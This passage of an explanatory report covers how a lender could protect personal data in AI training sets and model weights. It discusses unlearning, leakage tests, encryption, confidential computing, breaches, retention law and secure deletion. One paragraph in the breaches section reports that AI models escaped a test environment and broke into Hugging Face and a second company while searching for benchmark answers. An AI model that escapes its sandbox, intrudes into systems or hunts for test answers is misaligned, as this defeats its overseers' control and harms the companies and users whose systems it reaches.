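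This is a problem for a lender, whose files nearly all have the same layout. If it removes one customer's details and later fine-tunes the model on new customers' files, the fine-tuning could bring the removed details back, even though her file isn't used. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the unwanted text in many ways before removing it.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a method whose effect largely survived further training. Afterwards, the model answered only 3% of questions on the removed topics, even when the new data was closely related. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on two of the five removed topics, and its score on the other three rose to 15% after 1,000 steps. That is much better than earlier methods, but a regulator might not consider the risk insignificant if the removed data were a customer's account number.

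Compression stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. *QUAIL* (2026) explains how this can reverse unlearning. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, and compression rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. Both values round to 0.3, so the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

The evidence is mixed on whether compressing a model undoes unlearning. *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) each describe an unlearning method that still worked after compression to 4 bits per weight. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), gradient ascent also seemed to survive compression, but only because it had made the model almost useless. Hu and colleagues recovered little private data through compression alone. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), compression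 did not bring back what the model had unlearned, but further training did. A model that passes a compression test can therefore still regain unlearned data when its owner trains it again.

Approximate unlearning is a poor substitute for retraining when a lender has the resources to retrain, and it does not justify publishing the weights. It could still lower the risk from a large model that users can only query while the owner prepares a replacement.

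### Filters that hide the data

Output filters don't change a model's weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing data's influence on the weights from suppressing that data in the output, and warns that treating the two as interchangeable confuses people about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

Some methods presented as unlearning act as filters and leave the model's original weights unchanged. One adds instructions to the prompt that steer the model away from certain information. Another trains a second model on the unwanted data and subtracts its predictions from the first model's. Hu and colleagues point out that anyone who has the original weights can skip the extra step and recover the information immediately.

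A filter can also miss data in an unexpected form. A filter that looks for eight digits in a row may miss an account number written out in words, and one that looks for an exact sentence may miss a translation of it.

Filters are still useful while the lender keeps control of the weights, because they are cheap and work at once.

### What a failed extraction test proves

When a test extracts no personal data from a model, the data may be gone or the test may have been too weak. Brännvall and colleagues distinguish three types of evidence. Formal evidence, such as a differential privacy guarantee, puts an upper limit on leakage from any attack. Empirical evidence comes from attacks that someone has tried. Indirect evidence, such as records of how a developer built the model or signs of overfitting, supports a judgement about leakage without measuring it.

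A membership inference test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand illustrates the weakness of empirical evidence. If a lender applies the test to 1,000 customers whose records it used in training, the test will flag one customer on average even if the model leaks nothing. Without any leak, it will flag three or more customers about 8% of the time and four or more about 2% of the time, so the lender needs at least four flags to conclude that the model leaks at the usual 5% significance level.

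The test can therefore miss real leaks. Even if it catches every exposed customer, about 7 customers in 1,000 must be exposed for a 95% chance of four flags. That number rises to about 13 or 14 if the test catches only half of them, and to about 68 if it catches a tenth. Several customers could be exposed even if the result is clean, but the EDPB's standard applies to every customer.

Testing more people detects a smaller share of exposed records but not a smaller number:

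| Customers tested | Flags needed | Exposed customers needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | About 7 |
| 10,000 | 16 | About 13 |
| 100,000 | 118 | About 36 |

These figures depend on the test catching every exposed record, which the lender cannot know without checking the test itself. The lender can, for example, plant invented customers with random account numbers in the training data and count how many the test finds. If the test misses most of them, its failure to flag real customers is weak evidence that their records are not exposed. That failure is more reassuring if the test finds all the invented customers, provided that they resemble the real customers most at risk.

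Auditors can also use planted records to check a differential privacy guarantee. If an attack succeeds more often than the guarantee allows, that points to a mistake in the software or the calculation. A failed attack does not confirm the guarantee, because a better attack might expose a mistake.

An average can also understate the risk to the most exposed people. Brännvall and colleagues cite a case in which an attack identified 4% of training records overall but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. If that record belongs to a customer who asks for erasure, the lender can't use the 4% figure to show that her data is protected. If the lender retrains the model without her file, it doesn't need such a test, but it must be able to show that it found every copy of her data before retraining.

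## Whether encryption and access limits can keep data and weights safe

Retraining and testing take time, and a lender may have good reasons to keep its credit files and model in the meantime. If it does, it has to guard the datasets on the first view, and the weights as well on the second. Someone who favours early deletion could reply that nobody can steal a deleted file. How persuasive that is depends on how well the usual defences work.

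### Encryption and who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The standard method for stored files, AES-256, uses a key of 256 random bits. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every key would take more than 10⁵⁷ years, so thieves look for the key or for a place where the data is not scrambled.

The main American guidance on the subject, NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends encrypting data at rest, in transit and during processing. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI wrote it with their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Each kind of encryption depends on a different keyholder:

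| Where the data is | Who normally holds the key | Who can still read the data |
|---|---|---|
| At rest, on a disk or in cloud storage | The owner or its cloud provider | Anyone using an account that the storage system trusts |
| In transit, over a network | The computers at each end, which agree a fresh key for each connection | Whoever controls either end |
| In use, in a computer's memory | The processor, if it has confidential computing switched on; otherwise there is no key, because the data is unencrypted | The program doing the work and whoever controls it |

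The lender's storage system decrypts a file automatically for any account with permission to open it. Encryption at rest therefore protects the data from someone who buys a discarded drive, but not from someone who has stolen an engineer's password. If the cloud provider manages the keys, the lender also has to trust the provider's administrators. The lender can instead keep the keys on its own hardware, but it must still release them to the rented machine whenever it trains on the data.

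Keys need to be protected as carefully as the data. In May 2026, LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models, accidentally exposed a master key to one of its internal systems. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company noticed and removed the exposed file but never revoked the key. An attacker used the key in October, and users downloaded a tampered version of the tool about 49,000 times before the company withdrew it. This key gave access to a system rather than decrypting a file, but the same mistake with an encryption key would be equally serious.

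Encryption protects data only while the key stays secret, and the FTC's Safeguards Rule accounts for this. The rule requires US financial institutions to encrypt customer information at rest and in transit over external networks. Since May 2024, they have also had to notify the FTC when someone obtains unencrypted information about 500 or more customers without authorisation. Encrypted information counts as unencrypted here if that person also obtained the key.

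Encryption doesn't stop a model from leaking data through its answers. To answer a question, the server decrypts the weights, loads them into memory and calculates a reply. It then encrypts the reply and sends it to the user, whose computer decrypts it. If the model has memorised a customer's phone number and the user manages to extract it, the user can read the number even though every layer of encryption worked as designed.

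### Confidential computing

While an ordinary server runs a model, the prompts, answers and weights sit unencrypted in its memory. The software managing the machine, another customer with enough privileges, or someone with physical access could read them (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

A company that hosts AI models can honestly promise to store no user data and still have that data stolen during processing. In November 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many such companies, dropped three of them after researchers found that attackers had been stealing prompts from them for months. It also removed 125 connections from the list it offers to users who want no data retained, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

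Confidential computing runs computations on data inside protected hardware, so that the machine's operator cannot read the data while it is being processed. The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the operator never has, and detects attempts to tamper with that memory. On recent Nvidia AI chips, the protection also covers the links between the processor and the chips, and between the chips themselves.

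The lender still needs a way to know that the rented machine really is protected. This is the purpose of attestation, a signed proof of what software a machine is running. A lender could use it like this:

1. The machine starts in protected mode, and the processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The AI chip produces a similar report.
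3. The lender checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it meant to run.
4. If everything matches, the lender sends the key to its training data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory.

The fingerprint identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the lender's own training program copies customers' emails into an unprotected log, the emails will leak even though the attestation succeeds.

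Security teams have long worried that this protection would slow AI systems down too much. Recent measurements suggest that the cost is now small if engineers configure the software well:

| Measured by | Chip and task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100, answering questions | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200, answering questions, well configured | 1–3% |
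| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200, answering questions, unsuitable configuration | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight Nvidia B200s, training | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid ran each task twice on the same machine, once with the protection on and once with it off. They traced much of the slowdown to the encrypted channel through which the processor sends instructions to the AI chip. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the program sent about 181 instructions for each step, and a step took 6.4 milliseconds with the protection on and 2.6 with it off. When the program bundled all the instructions, the step took 2.59 milliseconds with the protection on and 2.50 with it off.

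Training slows down more because the eight chips constantly exchange results and encrypt every exchange. A ten-day run would take a little over a day longer. A lender that fine-tunes a small model on one chip would avoid these exchanges, so its training might slow down less, though Asad and Grunseid did not measure that case.

The two researchers work at Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but Chrapek and Copik, at the university ETH Zurich, also found a modest slowdown on an older chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also reports a fairly stable loss of throughput, and says that protection could reduce the number of simultaneous requests a larger model can handle. These studies all measured speed, and Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure.

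### Attackers who can reach the machine

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's confidential computing systems. SecurityWeek reports that these included the keys used for attestation, which attackers could exploit to run AI workloads without Nvidia's protection. A customer who relied on the signed attestation might then send data to an unprotected machine. Other researchers had already announced physical attacks on older Intel processors.

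Intel and AMD did not treat the finding as a fault to repair because they consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their technology is meant to prevent. Intel repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice named after the attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigation.

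That exclusion matters a great deal, because confidential computing appeals to customers mainly because they don't have to trust the company running the machine, and that company has physical access to it. The protection still helps against a remote intruder or a curious administrator who never enters the building, but the lender has to trust the data centre's locks, guards and staff.

Some providers have responded by adding evidence about location. Phala, which sells confidential cloud services, says that attestation proves "what is running, but not where it runs", and ties each of its servers to a known hardware identity and a verified data centre. This should make it harder to substitute a compromised machine, but the customer now also relies on whoever verified the data centre.

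An attacker may not always need physical access. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google found that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from the way a protected program uses shared parts of the processor. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent this by following its programming advice. A lender would therefore have to check how its software was written as well as which chip it runs on.

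*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint security review by Google and Intel that covered newer features, such as moving a protected virtual machine from one server to another while it runs. These features are convenient for cloud providers, but each adds something attackers can try to exploit.

Confidential computing is now cheap enough that a lender that rents machines to process credit data should probably use it, but it is a poor reason to give the data to a host the lender would not otherwise trust.

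### What attackers have taken

Most publicly reported losses did not require anyone to break encryption, and some happened because owners had left data open. OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) records that the security firm Legit Security found hundreds of AI servers and databases exposing emails, financial records and access keys. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. Wiz did not report finding model weights or the training corpus.

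Other losses came through a supplier. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, a criminal group took account and billing information and secrets such as access keys. In the second, attackers got into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and reached billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, says the second breach also affected model weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) dates the notices about it to 9 November.

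Three of Fireworks' customers then disclosed losses of their own:

| Customer | What the attackers reached | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, the taxi and delivery company | Drivers' personal data, including driving licence details | At least 7,870 people in three US states |
| Cursor, which makes a coding tool | Records of what its coding agents had done, some containing login credentials | Attackers used the credentials to tamper with an extension that Cursor distributed |
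| Notion, which makes workplace software | Transcripts of chats with its AI | Fewer than 1% of workspaces, with most transcripts not attributable to anyone |

The figure for Uber is a minimum and comes from breach notices to state authorities, as reported in Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). Uber had found no misuse of the data by then. The figures for Notion come from Arghire's *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).

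Uber had built a separate cloud environment for Fireworks, but the attacker logged in with Fireworks' valid credentials and Uber's alerts never went off (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Encryption at rest would not have helped, because the storage system would have decrypted the files for that login. Notion disconnected Fireworks and deleted the data it had stored there after a first warning on 2 November, but the breaches had happened in October.

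Suppliers of training data are also targets. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI companies, lost Meta's business because of a breach in 2026.

In another case, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, found in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. On 16 July, it was still assessing whether the breach had affected customers' or partners' data.

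OpenAI later acknowledged that its own models were responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that the models had escaped from a test environment and were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a benchmark. Fortune also confirmed that they had exploited a flaw in code that a customer was running at a second company, Modal Labs, which said its own systems were not at fault. The incident is relevant to any lender that classes its evaluation set as harmless test data, because the models were looking for test data.

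Model weights have also leaked. In early 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks came from within the small groups that had permission to use the weights. Insiders can take other valuable files too. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets, which concerned chips and data-centre systems.

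Open databases, stolen logins and careless insiders account for far more of these cases than weaknesses in encryption do, which suggests that a lender should look at those three first. But the cases are not a random sample, because companies discover and disclose only some breaches.

### Limiting who can reach the data

If the thief is likely to use a valid login, the lender has to limit what each login can do, and it can start by separating roles. An engineer who tunes a model rarely needs to read the original credit reports, and the person who manages the encryption keys doesn't need to open the files. If a third person controls the logs, neither of the other two can erase evidence of what they did.

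David advises companies to restrict every key they give a vendor to particular data and networks, to send vendors as little data as possible, and to practise cutting a vendor off quickly.

The American agencies and their partners recommend classifying data by sensitivity, setting access rules for each class, and generally giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. By that reasoning, a lender would protect a model trained on credit files as it protects the files themselves. The lender would then meet much of what the second view requires, whatever a court decides about the legal status of weights.

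The lender can require two people to approve the most sensitive actions, such as copying a checkpoint to another machine, so that one stolen password or one dishonest employee is not enough to carry them out. The rule slows work down, so people tend to look for ways around it if it covers routine tasks. It also fails if the second person approves every request without reading it.

Logs record who opened, copied or changed what. Hugging Face used more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct an intrusion at the company. But the attacker had moved through several internal systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards improved its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day. Logs also need protection, as Cursor's loss shows, because a log of prompts may contain everything a customer typed.

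A lender can also limit how much data may leave its network. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025, reasoning that weights are so large that a slow connection gives defenders time to notice a theft. The method is much less effective for smaller files. Suppose the lender caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second and stores each weight in two bytes:

| File | Size | Time to copy it out |
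|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning adapter with 40 million weights | 80 megabytes | 80 seconds |
| Files on 5,000 customers, at 20 kilobytes each | 100 megabytes | 100 seconds |
| Model with 7 billion weights | 14 gigabytes | About 4 hours |
| Model with a trillion weights | 2 terabytes | About 23 days |

The cap protects the largest models best. An adapter trained on private records is among the files most likely to hold personal details, but it is small enough that it could be copied out in under a minute and a half. To protect such files, the lender would need to block transfers by default and allow only specific ones.

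The strictest arrangement is a controlled environment, where analysts work with the data on isolated machines and a reviewer checks everything they want to take out. The agencies recommend similar isolation when they advise organisations to process sensitive data in secure enclaves. Hospitals and statistical offices have long used reviewed exports for research. A reviewer can quickly see whether a table of averages covers enough people, but nobody can check a file of weights by reading it. The reviewer has to rely on leakage tests, which have the weaknesses already described, or on evidence such as a differential privacy guarantee. A lender might reasonably keep the weights in the controlled environment and release only the model's answers.

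### Security levels and legal duties

In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed a scale for the security of model weights, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
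| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Its recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, reducing the number of people with access, and using confidential computing. The Fireworks attackers were a financially motivated criminal group, so they would fall under level 3. A lender with 5,000 customers is unlikely to attract a state's top-priority operation, but it can easily attract criminals, directly or through a supplier.

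AI laboratories have made similar security commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend stronger security as models become more dangerous, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes security a condition of deploying highly capable models. The companies set these policies themselves and can revise them.

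California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification. The law's main duties, including this one, apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

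The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code asks them to state which attackers they are defending against, encrypt stored weights, restrict and review access, and guard against insiders. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it.

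Both sets of duties are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, and they protect personal data only incidentally. Under the California law, a developer has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A thief could extract thousands of phone numbers from a stolen model without triggering that duty. The European code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download, even if the exempt model has memorised more personal data.

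Neither law would apply to a lender with a small fine-tuned model. In the United States, such a lender must follow the Safeguards Rule, which does not mention weights. In Europe, the GDPR's security duty covers the weights only if they are personal data.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does through distillation, which is training a new model on the existing model's answers. This doesn't require access to the weights file, so the competitor doesn't have to break the owner's encryption or bypass the limits on who can open the weights.

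A simple model is very easy to copy in this way. A scoring formula with twenty coefficients has the form

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀,

where the x's are facts about an applicant. It has 21 unknown numbers, counting b. A client who can choose the inputs and see exact scores needs only 21 suitable queries to work out all of them. Rounding the scores makes the copy less exact, and returning only "approve" or "decline" means that the client needs many more queries. A language model has billions of weights, so an imitator gets an approximation of its behaviour instead of the weights themselves.

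American companies say that competitors have done this to their language models on a large scale. Lawfare reports that Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, while Google described an attack with 100,000 queries. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which may look like ordinary use if the company examines each account alone.

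On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning about distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to its use in breach of the developers' terms and regional restrictions.

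U.S. agencies recommend that developers watch for unusual accounts and patterns of use, share intelligence with other companies and cloud providers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected imitators. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the agencies' warning as the government's most detailed public account of distillation so far.

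The agencies were concerned with stolen capabilities, but distillation can also spread personal data. If one of the model's collected answers includes a customer's phone number, the number enters the imitator's training set in plain text, and the new model may memorise it. That copy would remain even if the original lender later erased its files and destroyed its weights.

A lender can adopt the first two recommendations fairly easily by verifying its clients and watching for accounts that together cover an implausible range of questions. Altering answers is riskier, because a lender that wrongly suspects a genuine broker could make a false statement about a real applicant's credit.

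## Whether to keep training data or delete it, and how deletion is done

The sooner a lender deletes a training file, the less time anyone has to steal it. If a lender has a 2% chance each year of losing its training files to an intruder, it has about a 4% chance of losing them if it keeps them for two years and about an 18% chance over ten.

Deletion also leaves less for an intruder to take. Between late 2021 and early 2022, a breach at Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, involved the personal data of 10.1 million students. The FTC alleged that the company's security failures led to the breach. According to GovTech's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention* (2026), the agency ordered the company to improve its security and limit how long it keeps data. An old training set carries the same risk as other old records, although this case was not about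 AI.

Deleting the old files, however, destroys evidence the lender may need to defend itself in court, explain its model to a regulator, or find out whether the model has memorised someone's details.

Retention limits apply to the datasets, and also to the model weights if those are personal data. Even after deleting the data, the lender should keep its record of which data went into each model, in case it has to defend a model against a deletion order.

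### Legal limits on retention

The Disposal Rule sets no deadline for deletion, but the FTC's Safeguards Rule has had one since it was revised in 2021. Financial institutions must have procedures to securely dispose of a customer's information within two years of last using it to provide her with a product or service. eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002) still contained this requirement on 13 August 2026.

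If a customer repays her loan in June 2024 and has no further dealings with the lender, the two years end in June 2026. Training a model on her file in 2025 would not seem to restart that period, because training does not provide her with anything.

Under the rule, the lender may keep the information longer if it is necessary for business operations or another legitimate business purpose, if a law or regulation requires the lender to keep it, or if the way the lender maintains it makes targeted disposal not reasonably feasible.

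The business exception could undo much of the limit, because the rule does not define a legitimate purpose and a lender might say it will need the data to train its next model. But the lender must also review its retention policy periodically to minimise unnecessary retention, and it would struggle to justify keeping a dataset that nobody has opened since the project ended.

A lender might be able to keep a model under the exception for infeasible disposal. It is undecided whether weights count as customer information, but if they do, the lender could argue that it has no reliable way to remove one customer from them. The argument is much weaker for a training set in which every row has a customer number.

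Small lenders must still meet the deadline, even though the Safeguards Rule exempts institutions with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from some other duties, such as having a written incident response plan.

The deadline does not cover rejected applicants, because they never became customers. Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on credit discrimination, generally requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information it used to assess her, for 25 months after telling her the decision. For rejected applicants, the two rules therefore set a minimum retention period but no maximum. The lender can meet the minimum with one copy of each application, so Regulation B is no reason to keep another in a training set.

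Stricter rules apply to data that websites and apps collect from children under 13. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), published on 22 April 2025, amended the agency's rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The changes took effect on 23 June 2025, and McDermott Will & Schulte's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the COPPA Rule* (2025) gives 22 April 2026 as the compliance deadline.

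The COPPA rule already let companies keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which they collected it. Baker Botts' *Big Changes for Small Users* explains that the amended rule keeps that test and adds that companies may not keep the data indefinitely. A company must also publish a written policy stating why it collects the data, its business reason for keeping it and a time frame for deleting it. Fenwick's *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices* adds that the policy must be in the online privacy notice itself, not behind a link. The FTC set no maximum number of years, but it warned that it would hold companies liable for failing to delete data as required.

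The FTC also said that disclosing a child's data to third parties to train AI is "not integral" to a website or online service, in commentary quoted in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). A company therefore needs separate parental consent before it gives the data to an AI developer. Because the statement concerns disclosure to others, it does not settle when a company may train its own model on the data, but the retention limit still applies to the company's own training set.

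The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but it allows an organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. It permits longer storage for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics if the organisation has suitable safeguards. A lender could not keep ten years of customer emails merely because they might be useful for training a future model. It would have to define the purpose and justify the period, or anonymise the emails.

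### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit can require a company to keep data it had planned to delete. American companies generally must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect litigation, and lawyers call this suspension of deletion a litigation hold.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered private chats, in case they became relevant to the lawsuit. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* explains the court's reasoning that even short-lived data can be critical once litigation begins. A few days later, OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider. She declined, saying it was too early to decide whether the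 burden was proportionate.

On 9 October 2025, the judge approved the two sides' agreement to end the order, which lifted OpenAI's duty to save new logs as of 26 September. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes that the logs OpenAI had already saved remained accessible and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged.

In March 2026, the judge told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 9 July, the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence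 In NYT Copyright Fight*). In *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, O'Brien and Noveck (2026) quote a lawyer for the *Daily News* who called this "hiding and destroying evidence". OpenAI had not responded to the allegations when they wrote.

A lender that deletes a training set on a published schedule, before any dispute arises, can usually explain why the data is gone. If it deletes the set a week after a rejected applicant threatens to sue for discrimination, a court may suspect it of destroying evidence. Under a legal hold, the lender can move the relevant records to a separate store that only its lawyers can open, and still delete the rest on schedule.

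### What only the old data can answer

Regulators expect documentation, but not always the data itself. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, to be kept for ten years. The lender can document the source and cleaning of its training data without keeping every customer's emails for that long.

Repeating an experiment requires the training data. Suppose the lender's model starts recommending refusals for nearly everyone in one postcode. To find the cause, an engineer might remove some of the training examples, retrain the model and compare the results, which would not be possible with only a written description of the examples.

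Early deletion can make it harder to honour one customer's erasure request. To retrain the model without her file, the lender needs the other 4,999 files. If it deletes the training set as soon as the model is finished, it will have to either destroy the model or rely on unlearning, which may leave her details in the weights.

The lender also could not properly check whether her details were there, because the probability test described earlier needs her real details. She could supply her account number but not the notes that an employee wrote about her, and the lender could hardly ask every former customer for their details.

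The lender can keep some of these benefits without keeping the files. It can run leakage tests before deleting anything and store the results, although someone may later invent a stronger attack. To prepare for that, the lender can plant invented customers in the data before training. Their records contain nobody's personal data, so it can keep them indefinitely and use them to try new attacks on the old model.

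Another option is to keep a hash of each account number, which is a value that is easy to calculate from the number but hard to reverse directly. If the model ever outputs an account number, the lender can hash it and look for a match. But ten-digit account numbers have only ten billion possible values, and a thief who can test a billion a second would try them all in ten seconds. The lender therefore has to include a secret key in the calculation and protect that key. While the lender has the key, it can still link a hash to a customer who gives her number, so the hashes are probably personal data in Europe.

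Once a model is retired, deleting its training set after a last round of tests is on balance better than keeping it, unless a lawsuit or a record-keeping law requires the lender to keep it. The lender has more reason to keep the data while the model is in service, because it may need the data to repair the model.

### Clear, purge and destroy

Deleting a file in the ordinary way usually removes only its entry in the computer's index. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them, and free software can often recover them.

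The main American guidance on proper erasure is NIST's Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. The second revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) appeared on 26 September 2025 and replaced a version from 2014. Following it is voluntary for private companies. The Disposal Rule does not mention it, but a lender that follows a recognised standard will find it easier to argue that its measures were reasonable.

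The public draft from July 2025 defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", and describes three methods:

| Method | How it works | What it should defeat | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites all the space a user can reach, or resets the device | Recovery through the device's normal connection | Can miss hidden areas of a drive |
| Purge | Uses special erase commands, destroys the encryption key or, on some magnetic disks, applies a strong magnetic field | Recovery with the best laboratory techniques | The user often has to trust the manufacturer's commands |
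| Destroy | Burns, melts or breaks up the device | Recovery with the best laboratory techniques | Nobody can reuse the device |

Clearing works poorly on solid-state drives because they spread data around to reduce wear and keep spare space that the user cannot reach. In an example from the draft, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of storage, but the user can reach only 900. At 20 kilobytes per customer, the hidden 124 gigabytes could hold the lender's 5,000 customer files more than a thousand times over.

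Chandramouli and Hibbard say that overwriting a hard drive many times, as organisations used to do (in some cases up to 39 times), adds very little protection. They recommend purging or destroying the drive instead. They also advise against shredding or pulverising storage devices for anything but the least sensitive data, because data is now so densely packed. Shooting a hole in a drive may leave much of its data readable in a laboratory.

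The choice of method depends on how sensitive the data is and whether the device will leave the organisation's control. A lender moving a server between its own teams might accept clearing, but it should purge or destroy a drive before returning it at the end of a lease or exchanging it under warranty.

Erasing part of a drive is riskier than erasing all of it, because copies of the data may remain in other areas. A cloud provider often can't erase the whole drive, since it may hold several customers' files. The provider can reduce the risk by encrypting each customer's data with a different key.

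After the erasure, somebody has to verify that the procedure finished without errors and validate that it was the right one for the data and the device. A technician could run a powerful magnet over a solid-state drive exactly as the manual describes and still leave all the data in place, because these drives do not store data magnetically.

### Erasing the key

Cryptographic erase destroys every copy of the key to encrypted data, which makes the data unreadable but leaves it in place. It takes a fraction of a second regardless of file size, whereas overwriting a two-terabyte model at one gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes.

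Drives often use two keys. The first encrypts the data, and the second encrypts the first key. Destroying the second key is enough to make the data unreadable if nobody has an unprotected copy of the first key, or a copy that another key can unlock.

The method fails completely if a readable copy of the data or a spare key survives. It can go wrong for the lender in several ways:

- An engineer loads the customer files onto a drive in March and switches on encryption in April. Readable remnants of the March files may still be on the drive, and destroying the key does nothing to them. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erase in this case, or when nobody knows whether it applies.
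- The engineer encrypts everything from the start but copies one file to a laptop for debugging. Destroying the key has no effect on the laptop.
- The lender destroys the key in its key management system, but last week's backup of that system contains another copy. Anyone who has the backup and the scrambled files can read everything.

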